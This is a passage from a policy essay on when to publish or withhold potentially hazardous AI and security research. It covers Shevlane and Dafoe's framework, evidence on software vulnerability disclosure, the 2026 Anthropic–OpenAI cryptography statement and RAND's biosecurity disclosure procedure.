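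The first two factors produce the "Goldilocks zone" of readers who can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. The zone's width depends on what the publication contains. Even very capable readers gain from an insight that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had. If the publication includes a ready-made tool, people with almost no skill can use it too. A single paper's central idea can therefore help strong laboratories, while its code helps weaker ones and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train their own.

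Shevlane and Dafoe argue that if attackers would discover the knowledge themselves, that counts in favour of publishing. The only independent discovery they exclude is publication by other researchers. Researchers often say that withholding a paper is pointless because somebody else would publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because those other researchers face the same choice and could all use it too.

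This is a good rule for a field whose members can agree on a policy and mostly keep to it. It is less convincing when some members have already decided to publish. The French physicists of 1939 doubted that everyone would keep to a secrecy pact, and one group's silence can't do much if its rivals publish the next week. An author would still do better to ask the others than to assume they will publish regardless, since they may be publishing because they expect everyone else to.

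Shevlane and Dafoe mainly consider deliberate misuse, but they suggest asking the same questions about careless developers, who may be the more important readers for many speculative AI capabilities. A company could build a dangerous system for profit, without wanting to hurt anyone. In that case, defenders might be able to fix the technology itself, which could justify delaying publication until someone works out how.

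They also advise researchers to judge a line of research by what it is likely to become. Some people argued that GPT-2 was no use for propaganda because its output was hard to control, but researchers soon built models that were easier to steer. Speculative descriptions should be judged the same way, because they stay online while computing gets cheaper.

### Is software easier to defend than AI?

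AI researchers borrowed many of their arguments for openness from computer security. When somebody finds a flaw in a program, the company responsible can often write a fix, called a patch, within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers may well find the flaw even if nobody publishes it. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think that publishing software flaws often helps defenders, at least once the company has had time to write a patch.

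AI misuse is probably harder to defend against than software flaws, because it often exploits ordinary human habits. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no patch can change that. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but it would have to monitor private calls, and attackers could train their systems to fool it.

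The evidence on software is less favourable to openness than many AI researchers assumed. In *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2012) compared software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Fully disclosed flaws had a higher risk of a first attack after the report, and attacks on them spread faster. The journal version, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), also found that full disclosure sped up attacks.

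These results are consistent with Shevlane and Dafoe, who favour warning the company first. They suggest that even in software, where defence is relatively easy, publishing everything at once gives attackers a head start. Full disclosure could still be worthwhile despite faster attacks if it made companies fix flaws much sooner or write safer software.

Attackers have also become much faster. Security researchers measure the *time to exploit*, the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, it fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* puts the latest figure at about minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, about a week before the patch.

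An average below zero can still include attacks that came after the patch. If attackers exploited half the flaws 30 days before the patch and the other half 16 days after it, the average would also be minus seven. The average also excludes flaws that nobody exploited, which may be the ones defenders handled best.

Still, the fall suggests that attackers find many flaws without waiting for anyone to publish them, so keeping those flaws secret protects users less than it appears to. It also means that defenders can no longer count on having two months to install a patch, so publicly describing an unpatched flaw is more dangerous than it was in 2018.

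Shevlane and Dafoe may therefore be right that AI misuse is harder to defend against, but the difference has probably narrowed because software has become harder to defend. The difference also varies between AI models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can fix a weakness for all its users at once, much as a website's operator can, but a company can't do this for a model that people have already downloaded.

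### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. They did not say which systems were affected, how they had found the weaknesses or exactly when.

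The evidence on Shevlane and Dafoe's first factor is mixed. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third could too, and secrecy may not last long. But both companies have unusually strong models, and most criminals couldn't repeat the work. The discoveries may also be less independent than they look, because leading laboratories train their models on similar text and hire from each other. Without the dates, outsiders can't measure the time between the two discoveries, as they can between GCHQ's secret work on public-key cryptography and its later rediscovery.

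The strongest reason for withholding the methods is that most defenders don't need them. Organisations can protect themselves by switching to the post-quantum standards without knowing what is wrong with the old systems, whereas an attacker needs the methods. Unlike in most cases, the companies could therefore publish the warning and the fix while withholding the part that mainly helps attackers.

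The remedy is slow to spread, however, because organisations worldwide have to replace the cryptography in their own systems. Replacing it also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to switch and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. If other organisations move at the same speed, even a short delay before attackers learn the method could be useful.

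Attackers still learned something from the statement. A group with a strong model now knows there is something to find, so it has more reason to search. This was not entirely new information. In September, AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* had discussed the possibility that AI might undermine public-key encryption. A week before the statement, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, described speculation that AI laboratories were holding back dangerous results, though he gave a reason to doubt it. The American government then referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December, so when the companies spoke, they were mostly confirming what the government had said.

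Secrecy has a drawback here too, because outside cryptographers can't check how serious the weaknesses are or advise people which systems to replace first. Like the scientists who studied the botulinum toxin, the companies could overestimate or underestimate the danger. They shared the findings with the government, which gives some protection against error, but far fewer people can look for mistakes than if the work were public.

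A few days earlier, on 30 November, Anthropic had made the opposite choice and published AI-assisted research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some post-quantum systems. The research included a new attack, but Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that it would take quantum computing on an astronomical scale to threaten today's systems. Nobody could use the attack soon, while cryptographers needed the details to judge the new standards. The two decisions look consistent under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, since attackers' limited ability to use the knowledge and defenders' need for it both favour publication in the lattice case.

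Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, supports careful disclosure of weaknesses in systems that people are using, but she distinguishes this from slowing down the research. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave everybody less sure of what was safe. She also argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so adversaries could carry on if responsible researchers stopped.

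Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her in their statement, also have an interest in continuing their research. Her argument is sound for cryptography, and the two separate discoveries support her point about containment. A pause might still delay an adversary, especially one that learns from American research, but defenders would lose time too.

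Her argument is weaker for speculative AI capabilities. The companies point out in their statement that the cryptographic weaknesses have always existed, so defenders are better off knowing about them. But a dangerous AI system doesn't exist until somebody builds it, so research on how to build one can create the danger it was meant to reveal. Her argument applies much better to research that tests existing models for dangerous behaviour than to research that makes new models more dangerous.

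### Between silence and full publication

Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy institute, set out a procedure for deciding what to disclose in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. They ask researchers to fill in a short form before a project is approved, describing what hazardous information it might produce, who could misuse that information, how bad the harm could be and what benefits would be lost by withholding it. Researchers fill in a longer form within eight weeks of the project's start and repeat both forms at the end. The short form takes less than half an hour and the longer one about an hour.

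The researchers score the likelihood and the severity of misuse from 1 to 5, and a grid combines the scores into four possible recommendations:

- publish everything
- publish without the hazardous methods or data
- share the results only with selected people who need them
- don't do the research

For instance, a project with a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2 would go ahead, but the researchers would leave out the sensitive details when they published. The organisation's leaders make the final decision and can ask a board of experts for advice.

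The grid is crude for rare catastrophes. Atanda and colleagues warn that it can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box. If the outcome would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. They recommend calculating such cases directly. They tried out the questions in an exercise and on RAND's own projects, but don't report whether the procedure prevents harm. The procedure was also designed for biosecurity, so an AI version would need different questions, such as how much computing power a reader would need and how soon others would have the idea.

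Asking whether to withhold a description is probably most useful before writing begins, because an author who decides to withhold it then has no finished text to leak or defend. Lewis and colleagues warn that trying to suppress information late can backfire, because a public argument reveals which idea the experts fear. When the American government went to court to stop *The Progressive* from printing its article on the hydrogen bomb, the case suggested to readers that at least some of the article was right.

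Private review is the easiest option for someone working alone. Two or three knowledgeable readers can often tell whether an idea is old, wrong or more dangerous than the author realised. Consulting them also reduces the unilateralist's curse, as long as the author doesn't keep asking until somebody approves. If any reader can veto publication, each additional reader makes it more likely that a description worth publishing will be blocked.

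Delaying a description helps only if someone uses the time. In computer security, researchers wait before describing a flaw publicly so that the company that wrote the program can finish a patch. OpenAI borrowed this approach when it released GPT-2 in stages, but no single organisation could prepare the whole internet for artificial text. An author who waits six months should be able to name who will be better prepared by then. Waiting may also be worthwhile while a review is under way, because publication can't be undone.

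Leaving out detail works best when the warning and the instructions are easy to separate. Someone worried about an AI agent that cheats people when negotiating house sales could describe the harm, estimate who could build the agent and propose a legal safeguard, without explaining how to train it. The description would still draw attention to the idea, and without the details critics would find it harder to check whether the agent could work. If the basic idea is the dangerous part, leaving out the details achieves little.

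A restricted audience can check the details without making them public. Lewis and colleagues suggest verifying who gets access to hazardous information, though one of RAND's experts noted that information is hard to control after it is given to a government. With AI, the companies best able to defend against a new capability are often also the ones best able to build it, so a private warning could encourage one of them to develop it commercially. It would usually be safer to tell a government testing institute or an independent evaluator first, even if they then had to ask the companies for help with a defence.
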